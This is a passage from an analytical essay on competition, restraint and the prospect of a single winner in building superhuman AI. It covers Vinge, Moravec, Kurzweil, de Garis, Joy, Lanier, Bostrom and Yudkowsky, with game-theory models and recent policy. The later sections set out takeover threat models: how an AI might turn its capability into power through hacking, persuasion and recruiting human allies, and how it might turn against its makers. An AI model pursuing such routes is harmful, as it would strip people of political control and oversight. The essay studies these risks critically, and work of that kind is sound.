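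Motives vary, however. Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026) reports that somebody fired 13 shots at a city councilman's front door in Indianapolis and left a note reading "No Data Centers". A researcher quoted by WDBO said that extremists who target data centres mix anti-technology, anti-government and environmental ideas.

De Garis expected the first violence to come from a fringe, so these cases fit the early part of his sequence. The later steps require organised groups that approve of killing, but the most vocal groups warning about AI have condemned violence. After the attack on Altman's home, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which wants a halt to AI development, also condemned the attack. It said the suspect had joined its online forum about two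 years earlier but had never held a role in the group.

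## The claim that competition makes it unstoppable

Groups such as PauseAI want governments to halt AI development by law and agreement. All four writers doubted that this could work. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Their shared reason was competition:

1. Each advance in machine intelligence gives whoever adopts it an advantage over rivals.
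2. There are rivals who could adopt it.
3. No authority can make all of them hold back.
4. So anyone who holds back alone falls behind, and a ban only changes who gets there first.
5. A long enough series of such advances leads to machines more intelligent than people, so somebody will build them.

The first premise is convincing for machines that do what their owners want. But Vinge held that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, and a country that builds a machine it cannot control gains no advantage over its rivals. Competition therefore better explains why people would come close to building such a machine than why they would build it. They might build it because they misjudged the danger or didn't realize how close they were. Vinge thought the second quite possible, and imagined surprised researchers protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

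### Four kinds of competition

Vinge made the broadest version of this claim. He thought the competitive advantage of automation, "economic, military, even artistic", was so compelling that laws against it would only let someone else get ahead.

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) asked why any sane person would rush into the age of intelligent machines. He answered that societies evolve under pressure, as organisms do, and that those that expand fastest eventually dominate. If the United States unilaterally stopped developing technology, he argued, it would fall either to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would then matter no more than the opinions of a religious cult.

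By 2000, the competitors in Moravec's argument were companies. He told the Stanford conference on spiritual robots that the chance of stopping the new technologies was "essentially zero", because they needed no special materials and because a firm with a slightly better process grows at another's expense. He recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were beating American ones.

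The argument from competition is stronger between countries than within one. A law that applies to every firm in a market removes the competitive disadvantage of obeying it, which is why a car maker can afford to fit pollution controls that its customers would not pay for. Moravec's own proposals for pensions and anti-trust rules require governments to control superintelligent companies, so he can hardly assume that governments cannot control the human-run companies that come first.

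Moravec also argued that a worldwide halt would be a disaster, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some other accident would destroy a species that had stopped growing. That is a reason not to stop for ever, but a weak argument against a delay. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction per century, the species would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the real risk is probably lower. Waiting a century to make the machines safer would therefore add little risk of extinction from natural hazards.

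De Garis saw defence ministries as central to this competition. In the essay he wrote in 1989, he predicted that military powers would refuse to stop in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". In his 2008 paper, he named the two sides as the United States and China, and added that an artificial-brain industry would by then be too large to stop easily. However, generals want soldiers that obey. De Garis himself observed that an atomic bomb has the great advantage of being too stupid to escape human control, an advantage an artilect would lack.

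Kurzweil treated technology as a continuation of evolution, but he described it as driven by commerce. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version sold for about a quarter of the price, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. He expected human-level machines to come from millions of such improvements, each of them profitable, and wrote that we would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop them. His example makes it hard to say which improvement a government should forbid, but capitalist countries ban profitable products fairly often, so it doesn't show that a government could never forbid one.

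### When holding back fails and when it can last

An example with two countries and invented numbers shows how much the choice to build a superhuman machine depends on the danger of losing control of it. Higher numbers are better. If neither country builds one, each gets 3. If only one builds and keeps control of its machine, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build and keep control, they compete expensively and get 1 each. If any machine escapes human control, both countries get −5.

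| This country | Its rival | This country's payoff if control is certain | Its payoff with a 20% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Builds | Holds back | 4 | 2.2 |
| Holds back | Builds | 0 | −1 |
| Builds | Builds | 1 | −0.2 |

When control is certain, each country does better by building whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country that was sure its rival would keep a promise not to build would still gain by breaking its own. The two countries need a penalty for cheating that is larger than the one point a cheat gains.

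A 20 per cent chance of escape changes the best choice. A country still does better to build if its rival is building, but if the rival holds back, holding back pays 3 and building only 2.2. Neither side then wants to break an agreement that it believes the other is keeping. If *r* is the chance that a machine escapes, holding back is the better choice when a country's confidence that its rival is also holding back is greater than

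*(1 − r) / 8r*

| Chance of escape | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 10% | No level is enough |
| 15% | 71% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

The formula assumes that a race is no more dangerous than a single project. If racing made both countries careless and raised the chance of escape from 20 per cent to more than a third, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was building.

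Vinge and de Garis thought control was close to hopeless, which would put them near the bottom of the table. If governments agreed with them, two rivals could hold back without trusting each other much, so Vinge's remark about governments in deadly fear is hard to defend for two countries. It is easier to defend for many, because one optimist is enough to start a race. If each of 20 developers is independently 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only 36 per cent.

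Verification can supply the missing confidence, but it has to be quick. In most long rivalries, a country that catches its opponent cheating can retaliate later. Shulman (2011) argued that a state only a few months ahead at the start of an intelligence explosion might leave its rivals many technological generations behind and unable to retaliate. Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret project before it succeeded. An essay in the Foresight Institute's archives raised a similar worry about nanotechnology, warning that secret, fast-changing arsenals would shorten warning times. It proposed a combination of arms control, verification and collective security.

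### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy made the best-known case for holding back in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, April 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves and because knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them. He considered moving into space, but thought people would take their problems along. He also considered defensive shields, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines, but feared that such a shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect. That left "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

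Joy did not think this would be easy. He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been relatively easy to verify, because their military and civilian uses were reasonably separate and tests released radioactivity that others could measure. The new technologies were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to look inside private companies and computer networks, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would also have to report colleagues who broke the rules. Joy still thought the timing was favourable, because no war was driving the work as one had driven the Manhattan Project.

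Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers, and defended him against people who thought the technologies were a century away, but the two disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil called abandoning technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments. He argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people. He preferred "fine grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline against nanobots that can reproduce in the wild. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) was harsher, calling Joy's idea unrealistic and accusing him of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

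The argument about cancer is strong against a ban on all biotechnology, but weaker against a ban on superhuman machines that leaves existing medical software alone. The argument that a ban would drive research underground depends on how large the facilities must be. A few people can hide a small biology laboratory, but they would struggle to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Hiding the work becomes easier as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

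Moravec answered at Stanford that defenders would outnumber attackers. If somebody released an engineered disease, he said, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on making it. That has often been true of diseases, though many people may die first. But disease is a poor guide to a superhuman machine that can copy itself, because the defenders may not continue to outnumber the attackers.

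### Lanier on technology as destiny

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, objected to the idea that technology has a course of its own. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accused writers such as Kurzweil and Moravec of sharing a doctrine of "historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies. He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". He agreed that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but held that individual people doing specific things would be responsible for whatever happened.

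The two-country example shows when he is right. If building is better whatever the rival does, a prediction that everybody will build doesn't affect either country's choice. If each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, the prediction can cause the race, because it makes each less confident that the other will hold back. With a 20 per cent chance of escape, both governments would build once persuaded that the other was more likely than not to do so.

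Kurzweil answered the charge of predestination in 2001, writing that words such as "destiny" described the end result, while his reasons for predicting it were economic. That is fair, and competition can produce an outcome that no participant wants. Lanier's appeal to individual responsibility does not help much with that problem, since a single engineer who resigns is easy to replace. But the remedy also depends on human action, such as making and enforcing a law.

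Lanier also doubted that machines would take over because, he argued, software was not improving as hardware did. Ten years earlier, a program had indexed the files on his laptop in about an hour, and the same job now ran overnight on a far faster laptop. He expected mediocre software to keep most of humanity employed on "a planet of helpdesks". This part of his essay has aged badly, because AI systems now write a great deal of software, but his objection to inevitability does not depend on it.

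### Where restraint has worked

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the programme unilaterally in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. As Joy explained in Wired, the United States had realised that such weapons took an enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy, so developing them would add to the threats against it. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a vast programme after signing it. The United States did not restart its own programme and held back for decades while its main rival cheated, which a great power could not risk doing according to the competition argument.

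A thief can copy a finished AI system, like a biological weapon, for far less than its developer spent building it. But biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. A country that gave up AI would lose much more, because AI is useful to armies and businesses at every stage of its development.

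Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, although Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997 and Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries forbid human cloning, but no binding treaty covers the whole world, so the third premise of the competition argument is true of cloning. Yet the predicted race has not happened. Like AI research, cloning takes place in civilian laboratories that may be hard to monitor, but a country with cloned babies would be no richer or stronger than its neighbours, and the many failed pregnancies would horrify the public.

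Nuclear weapons offered countries a large advantage. After the Second World War, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others proposed that countries hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The resulting Baruch Plan went to the United Nations in June 1946 but failed amid mutual distrust, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Later efforts to limit nuclear weapons were more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, although New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

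Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for AI, because powerful rivals accepted limits on something they badly wanted. The most capable AI systems also resemble nuclear weapons in depending on physical materials. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, but training these systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count. Inspectors would find it harder to tell how the chips were being used, since the same data centre can run a harmless service or train a dangerous system. The timing is also less favourable for AI, because countries limited nuclear weapons after several had built them, while a limit on superhuman machines might be useless once the first one existed.

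### De Garis's world government

De Garis saw that an authority over all the rivals would remove the problem. In 1989 he wrote that the question of artilects was by itself a very strong reason to set up a "skeleton world government" within a generation. He thought global telecommunications and the spread of a world language made this less naive than it sounded. But he expected the question to become urgent in 20 to 50 years, and thought a world state strong enough to enforce a ban was unlikely to form by then.

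This is hard to reconcile with his later forecast. In the 2008 paper, de Garis expected a global government to exist by about 2050 and the Terrans to seize it in a coup shortly before their first strike. But he also wrote that Cosmism would become entrenched in the American and Chinese defence ministries because neither could let the other get ahead. A working world government would remove much of that pressure, and it could ban artilects decades before any war over them.

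De Garis could reply that the rivalry would come before the new government and leave it with an industry too powerful to shut down. Hidden groups of Cosmists might also survive. But then the danger would come from weak enforcement against a minority, and the claim that great powers cannot risk stopping would no longer explain the war.

### Attempts at restraint in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. The statement is not binding, and its first condition would be hard to reconcile with competition, because developers have the strongest incentive to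 build before a rival when everybody believes that the machine will stay under control.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026) that Sanders was still pressing for a pause and a ban in the Senate. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

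Casar has meanwhile made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is close to what Kurzweil meant by fine-grained relinquishment, and it targets the step that Good's intelligence explosion depends on. The ban would be hard to verify, as Joy's test requires, because companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. Inspectors would have to decide how much of that work a machine may do before it counts as improving itself.

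The US government opposes anything so strong. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted President Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). The condition about China is the usual competition argument, but it leaves room for limits that China also accepts.

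China's government has moved towards more regulation at home. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In the two-country example, a government that believed this would have good reason to prefer joint restraint. But an essay does not commit the government to stopping, and domestic safety standards do not let the United States check what Chinese laboratories are building.

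## From many successors to a single winner

Competition can push many rivals to build superhuman machines without any one of them winning. Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and de Garis mostly wrote about populations of machines or factions of people. From the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a different forecast, in which one AI project or system gets so far ahead that it can decide the future for everyone else.

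### What winning would mean

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". By this definition, a project can have the advantage without using it.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory.

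A decisive advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and may have had a decisive advantage, but it did not take over the world. Countries could also agree to form a singleton when none of them was strong enough to impose one. A singleton might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach. Moravec's Earth would therefore not be a singleton once the Exes (his self-redesigning machines and former humans) had settled in space.

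The argument for a single winner has four premises:

1. One project gets ahead of the others in building superhuman AI.
2. Its lead in capability grows during the takeoff, the period in which machines go from the human level to far beyond it.
3. The lead converts into enough power to overcome everyone else, which gives the holder a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The holder uses that power to stop others from catching up, and so forms a singleton.

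The winner could be the people who run the project or the machine itself. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine might assert itself against its makers as well as the rest of the world. In either case, most people would lose political control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the challenges people should prepare for.

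### How the idea grew out of Vinge's

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading, on page 47, that history would reach a singularity beyond which extrapolation fails. He decided that Vinge was right and thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." At that time he was willing to accept that superhuman machines might take people apart for spare atoms, an outcome he later saw as a catastrophe to prevent.

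Hanson invited Good, Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others, to the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas. Of these four, only Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed comments. That September, in a mailing-list thread about Vinge, Bostrom answered a message from Yudkowsky by defining a singleton as a power with no external competition, limited only by physics and by standards it sets itself. He claimed that a permanent one would form in the "non-distant future". By 2005 he had weakened this to the claim that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. In a later message to the list, Bostrom explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds but would not permit the wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson had described.

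Vinge came close to the idea. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, he imagined two countries with military programmes to build superhuman minds, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take enormous risks in the final hours, and he thought humanity might not survive. But he did not work out how far ahead the leader would get. The scenario he thought most likely, a sudden takeoff spread over many small systems, had no leading project.

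Yudkowsky separated his own view from Vinge's and Kurzweil's in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had helped to found. He distinguished three ideas, each with a modest version and a strong one:

- **Accelerating change**, which he attributed to Kurzweil. Technology speeds up because it feeds on itself. In the strong version, it follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts.
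- **The event horizon**, Vinge's idea. Minds greater than human will make the future very strange. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about it.
- **The intelligence explosion**, which he attributed to Good and himself. Greater intelligence can improve intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

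The modest versions support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, for example, assumes both that the future is predictable and that superhuman designers won't speed up progress beyond the curve. Of the three strong versions, only the last gives a leading project a reason to expect its lead to grow.

Bostrom borrowed in a more piecemeal way. In *Superintelligence*, he called Vinge's essay "seminal" and quoted Good's argument at length, but he dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* drew on Moravec's retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power.

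### What the earlier writers had already accepted

All four earlier writers accepted some version of the claim that capability leads to power. They differed from Bostrom mainly over whether a single holder would have that power.

| Premise | Moravec | Vinge | Kurzweil | De Garis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project leads | Denied that a lead would last | Considered it in his arms-race story | Denied it, since progress comes in many small steps | Thought of a leading faction, the Cosmists |
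| Its lead grows | Held this of space against Earth, but not of one Ex against the others | Never considered it, though his runaway implies it | Never considered it for rival projects | Never considered it for rival projects |
| The lead becomes power | Held this of the Exes as a group | Held this of superhuman minds | Conceded it for a hostile AI | Held this of artilects |
| The holder takes over | Never considered a single holder | Left it open | Never considered a single project doing so | Feared that artilects might, but not one project |

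De Garis came closest to accepting the whole argument. His Terrans strike first because they believe nobody could defeat an artilect once it had been built. But he worried about machines having power over humanity, and gave little thought to what the first group of Cosmists to succeed might do to the second.

### How a lead grows

Suppose that two projects follow the same path, with the second a fixed time behind the first. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

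*2<sup>lag / doubling time</sup>*

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| Two weeks | About 8,000 times |
| One week | 67 million times |

Fast growth turns a short delay into a huge advantage. But in ordinary exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. The ratio increases only if growth accelerates.

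The extreme case is growth that would reach infinity at a definite date. In the simplest version, capability is inversely proportional to the time remaining before that date. If the leader has a time *s* left and the follower is a time *L* behind, the follower has *s* + *L* left, and the ratio of their capabilities is

*(s + L) / s = 1 + L/s*

The leader is twice as capable as its rival when the time left before the date equals the lag between them, 11 times as capable when a tenth of that time is left, and 101 times when a hundredth is left. With a six-month lag, a hundredth is less than two days. This version corresponds to Ord's equation with *p* equal to 2. If *p* is 1.5, growth accelerates less strongly, but the ratios are larger (4, 121 and about 10,000) because capability rises as the inverse square of the time left. A runaway like Vinge's therefore supplies the second premise, although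 he never used it to compare rivals.

No real machine becomes infinitely capable. The leader slows down as it approaches some physical limit, the follower reaches that limit one lag later, and the ratio falls back towards 1. The advantage is temporary unless the leader uses it to stop the follower, so the argument needs its fourth premise.

Bostrom reached similar conclusions by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, the result depends on when progress speeds up. He gave the example of a takeoff that lasts a year. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until a "crossover" after which the machine contributes more to its own improvement than people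 do, and then explosive for three months. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

To see how long technological leads have lasted, Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union achieved six technologies. The second country was about four years behind with the atomic bomb, a month behind in putting a person into space and five years behind with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Older monopolies lasted much longer. China, for example, kept the secret of silk for thousands of years. Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. None of these technologies improved itself, so the history is a poor guide to how much such a gap would matter with AI.

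The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers read publications, hire away staff, steal designs and benefit from knowing that something is possible. Bostrom compared this to a cyclist sheltering from the wind behind another. A rider who falls too far back loses the shelter, and a project too far behind might likewise be unable to understand or use the leader's work. The leader might also guard its secrets better than a human organisation can, because the parts of a single AI need not have interests of their own and nobody could bribe them.

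### From capability to control

Being far ahead of the next project is not the same as being stronger than everybody else. Suppose a project has a share *f* of the world's resources. To match the rest of the world, it must get more out of each unit of resources than others do by a factor of

*(1 − f) / f*

A project with 5 per cent of the world's resources must multiply them by 19 to match the rest of the world, while one with a hundredth of 1 per cent must multiply them by about 10,000. Readers discussed this problem in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online group on Bostrom's book run by KatjaGrace (2014). The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out there that a billion-dollar project that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to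 steal everyone else's.

Another reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project need not outproduce the whole economy. It might only have to defeat the main armies, or it might steal resources, impersonate companies and keep its opponents from cooperating. Bostrom listed six abilities that could turn intelligence into power: improving intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Some of these need little equipment at first, because a machine could hack into computers instead of buying them and persuade people to do work that would otherwise require robots.

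The group also argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One reader took them as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could defeat millions. Others answered that disease had helped the Spanish and that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a well-known AI forecaster, replied that an AI could recruit human allies too, perhaps as the adviser to one side in a war. That seems right, so the number of people on the AI's side at the start may not matter much. But the Aztecs did not know the Spanish were coming. A surprised world would be far easier to defeat, and Christiano expected the world to be much better prepared by the time human-level AI looked close.

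Even a project that could take over might choose not to. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union while the Americans still had a monopoly. The United States did neither. An attack would have killed an appalling number of people. Bostrom argued that people also hold back because they rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of getting more, they follow moral rules, and they can't be sure how a conquest will turn out. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25.

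Bostrom argued that these restraints might not apply to an AI. It might want unlimited resources, have no rules against taking them, foresee the results more clearly and have no fellow conspirators. A large enough lead could also make a takeover almost bloodless, which would tempt people as well as machines. The argument about conspirators is strong only for a single unified agent, because a thousand copies of an AI might develop different aims. The other arguments depend entirely on the machine's values, since an AI that valued human self-government would not take over merely because it could.

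### Hanson and Yudkowsky on one winner or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Both thought AI could eventually make the world change very fast, but Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together.

He argued that progress usually consists of many small improvements made by different people. A firm that invents a better tool still buys most of its other tools and knowledge from outside, and makes money by selling its invention. An AI project would do the same, so its rivals and customers would grow along with it. He had argued earlier that the easiest improvements come first, which would also make it hard for one project to keep pulling ahead on its own.

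Hanson also relied on the history of growth. He estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming and about every 6 years under industry. Another change of the same size would bring a doubling time of about two weeks. No single group came to rule the world after farming or industry began, and he expected the next speed-up to spread widely too.

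This history is less reassuring than it looks. With a two-week doubling time, a project six months behind would be about 8,000 times less capable, so gaps would have to shrink as growth sped up to prevent a single winner. Gaps have shrunk in years, since farming took thousands of years to spread around the world and industry took hundreds. But they have grown when measured in doublings. A thousand-year delay was only about one doubling of a farming economy, while a hundred-year delay is about sixteen doublings at Hanson's industrial rate. The comparison is rough because actual growth was slower than that for much of the industrial period. Still, industrial countries gained enormous power over the rest of the world in the nineteenth century, and no singleton emerged because several of them industrialised at about the same time.

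Yudkowsky replied that improvements to a mind may not spread as tools do. People can learn from one another because their brains have nearly the same design. When human ancestors evolved better brains, they did not trade the improvement to chimpanzees, and humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees. An AI that rewrote its own design might likewise gain abilities that its competitors could not buy or install. It could then use those abilities for its next redesign, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares local explosions with ones that spread across many participants.

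The chimpanzee example shows that one group can leave another permanently behind, but genes can't cross between species, whereas a rival can steal a computer file. Hanson's comparison with ordinary firms has the opposite weakness, because no firm's product has yet been able to take over the firm's research. The dispute depends largely on which improvements matter most. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better AI software, those that also need better chip designs, and those that need more chip factories as well. A company could keep a software explosion largely to itself, but an explosion that required new factories would make it depend on suppliers in many countries, any of which might cut it off or demand a share.

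### What unchecked competition could destroy

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that many competing agents could destroy everything people value, even without a war, although they sound safer than one all-powerful winner. He criticised the belief that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so in the past. He argued that this record is weak evidence, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where evolution had gone well enough to produce them, and that even a reliable trend can end.

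Bostrom's first scenario begins when people learn to copy their minds into computers. To save effort, these "uploads" start buying mental skills such as arithmetic and language from specialists, and eventually pay a certified module to make their personal decisions. Uploads that still prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. The economy might end up as a network of modules with no conscious mind anywhere in it. He objected to a rich and brilliant civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it, not to machines replacing biological people.

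In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but have no fun. Humour, art, love and games helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not always do so. The most successful minds of the future might do only dull work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

People escape this kind of pressure today because they have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. An upload could copy itself immediately. If one upload and its copies doubled every day, they would outnumber humanity in 33 days. Income per head would fall until nobody could afford more copies, and any government that guaranteed each copy an income would go bankrupt. Moravec's pension avoids this problem only because people who become Exes have to give it up.

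Bostrom doubted that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need to do, and an auditor would learn more by inspecting a mind directly than by reading its poetry. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

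The minds that people value could lose by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving with a shrinking share of all resources. If they begin with half of them and increase their holdings by 2 per cent a year while their competitors manage 3 per cent, after 500 years they will have about 20,000 times as much as they started with, but less than 1 per cent of the total. Bostrom considered even this a disaster, because the competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. People who care mainly about those already alive may find this outcome quite acceptable.

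Bostrom saw two possible remedies. Preventing ruthless minds from ever appearing would probably require a society that never changed, and some people would already choose to become such minds if they could. The better remedy was to change which traits bring success, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental skills and subsidising minds that keep the traits people value. He gave three reasons why a free market would not do this by itself. Powerful competitors might rob the others or get the law changed. Minds that begin with good values might lose them over time. Even if everybody wanted minds with good values to exist in the distant future, each person would leave it to others to pay for them.

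A single country could not apply the remedy for long. Its taxes would make it less productive than countries without them, and the same selection would start again between countries. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors and so can survive being less efficient.

This answers Moravec directly. Moravec's Earth taxes its robot firms to support people, and his untaxed Exes eventually outgrow it. In Bostrom's terms, Earth is a local power that tries to control its own evolution and loses to neighbours that don't. The remedy would have to cover space too, and be in place before the first Exes left. Moravec probably would not have wanted it, because he thought the Exes were worthy heirs. Bostrom replied to that attitude that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved itself fitter than mammals, but nobody would call its victory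 good.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody had good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either was likely. He also accepted that competition might not eliminate the minds people value, because intelligent agents can form alliances. If agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of those minds might be safe in the winning one. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, and its members would have gone through a damaging struggle to reach it.

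A year later, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom set out the dangers of this remedy. People in a badly governed country today can leave or see that others live better, and neighbouring countries can overtake it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and good enough surveillance might keep it in power for ever. It could also destroy what people value as soon as it formed, while unchecked competition might take a very long time to do so. Even people who accept that the world will eventually need a singleton therefore have a strong reason to be careful about who forms it and how.

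### Three cases

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the same events. The last row of the table represents the single-winner argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed.

| Account | One laboratory is a month ahead | Automated firms own most capital | A global ban is only half enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Rivals soon catch up | People live on taxes until the law fails | Firms go where the ban does not reach |
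| Vinge | The whole transition may fit into the month | The Singularity is getting close | Somebody else builds the machine |
| Kurzweil | A month hardly matters on a smooth curve | People keep up by merging with machines | The least responsible people continue |
| De Garis | The Terrans may have to strike at once | Fear turns more people into Terrans | The Cosmists arm themselves in secret |
| Single winner | The month may decide everything | Nobody has won yet | A hidden project may gain a longer lead |

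Whether a one-month lead would be decisive depends almost entirely on how growth accelerates. In a simple model by Bostrom, a machine's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capability would reach infinity 18 months after the crossover. Ten months after the crossover, a laboratory with a one-month lead is only about 15 per cent more capable than a rival on the same path. By the time the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold since the crossover, the rival's has grown about 25-fold, so the leader is 40 times as capable. It then has roughly a month to use this advantage before the rival reaches the same level.

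That might be long enough to disable one competitor by hacking, but it is very little time to overcome every government. For most of the 18 months, Kurzweil and Moravec would look right, because customers would barely notice the difference between the two laboratories' products. A government that waited for visible proof of a decisive lead would get it only in the last few weeks. De Garis's Terrans would have the same difficulty, since they would have to organise an attack before most people saw any reason for one.

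If automated firms own most capital, nobody has a decisive strategic advantage as long as the firms compete and governments can still tax them or break them up. Moravec's account fits this case best, because he described how people could live in such an economy and how they might lose their protection. Kurzweil's human-machine merger would help those who could afford it, but buying better implants would not give people shares in the firms.

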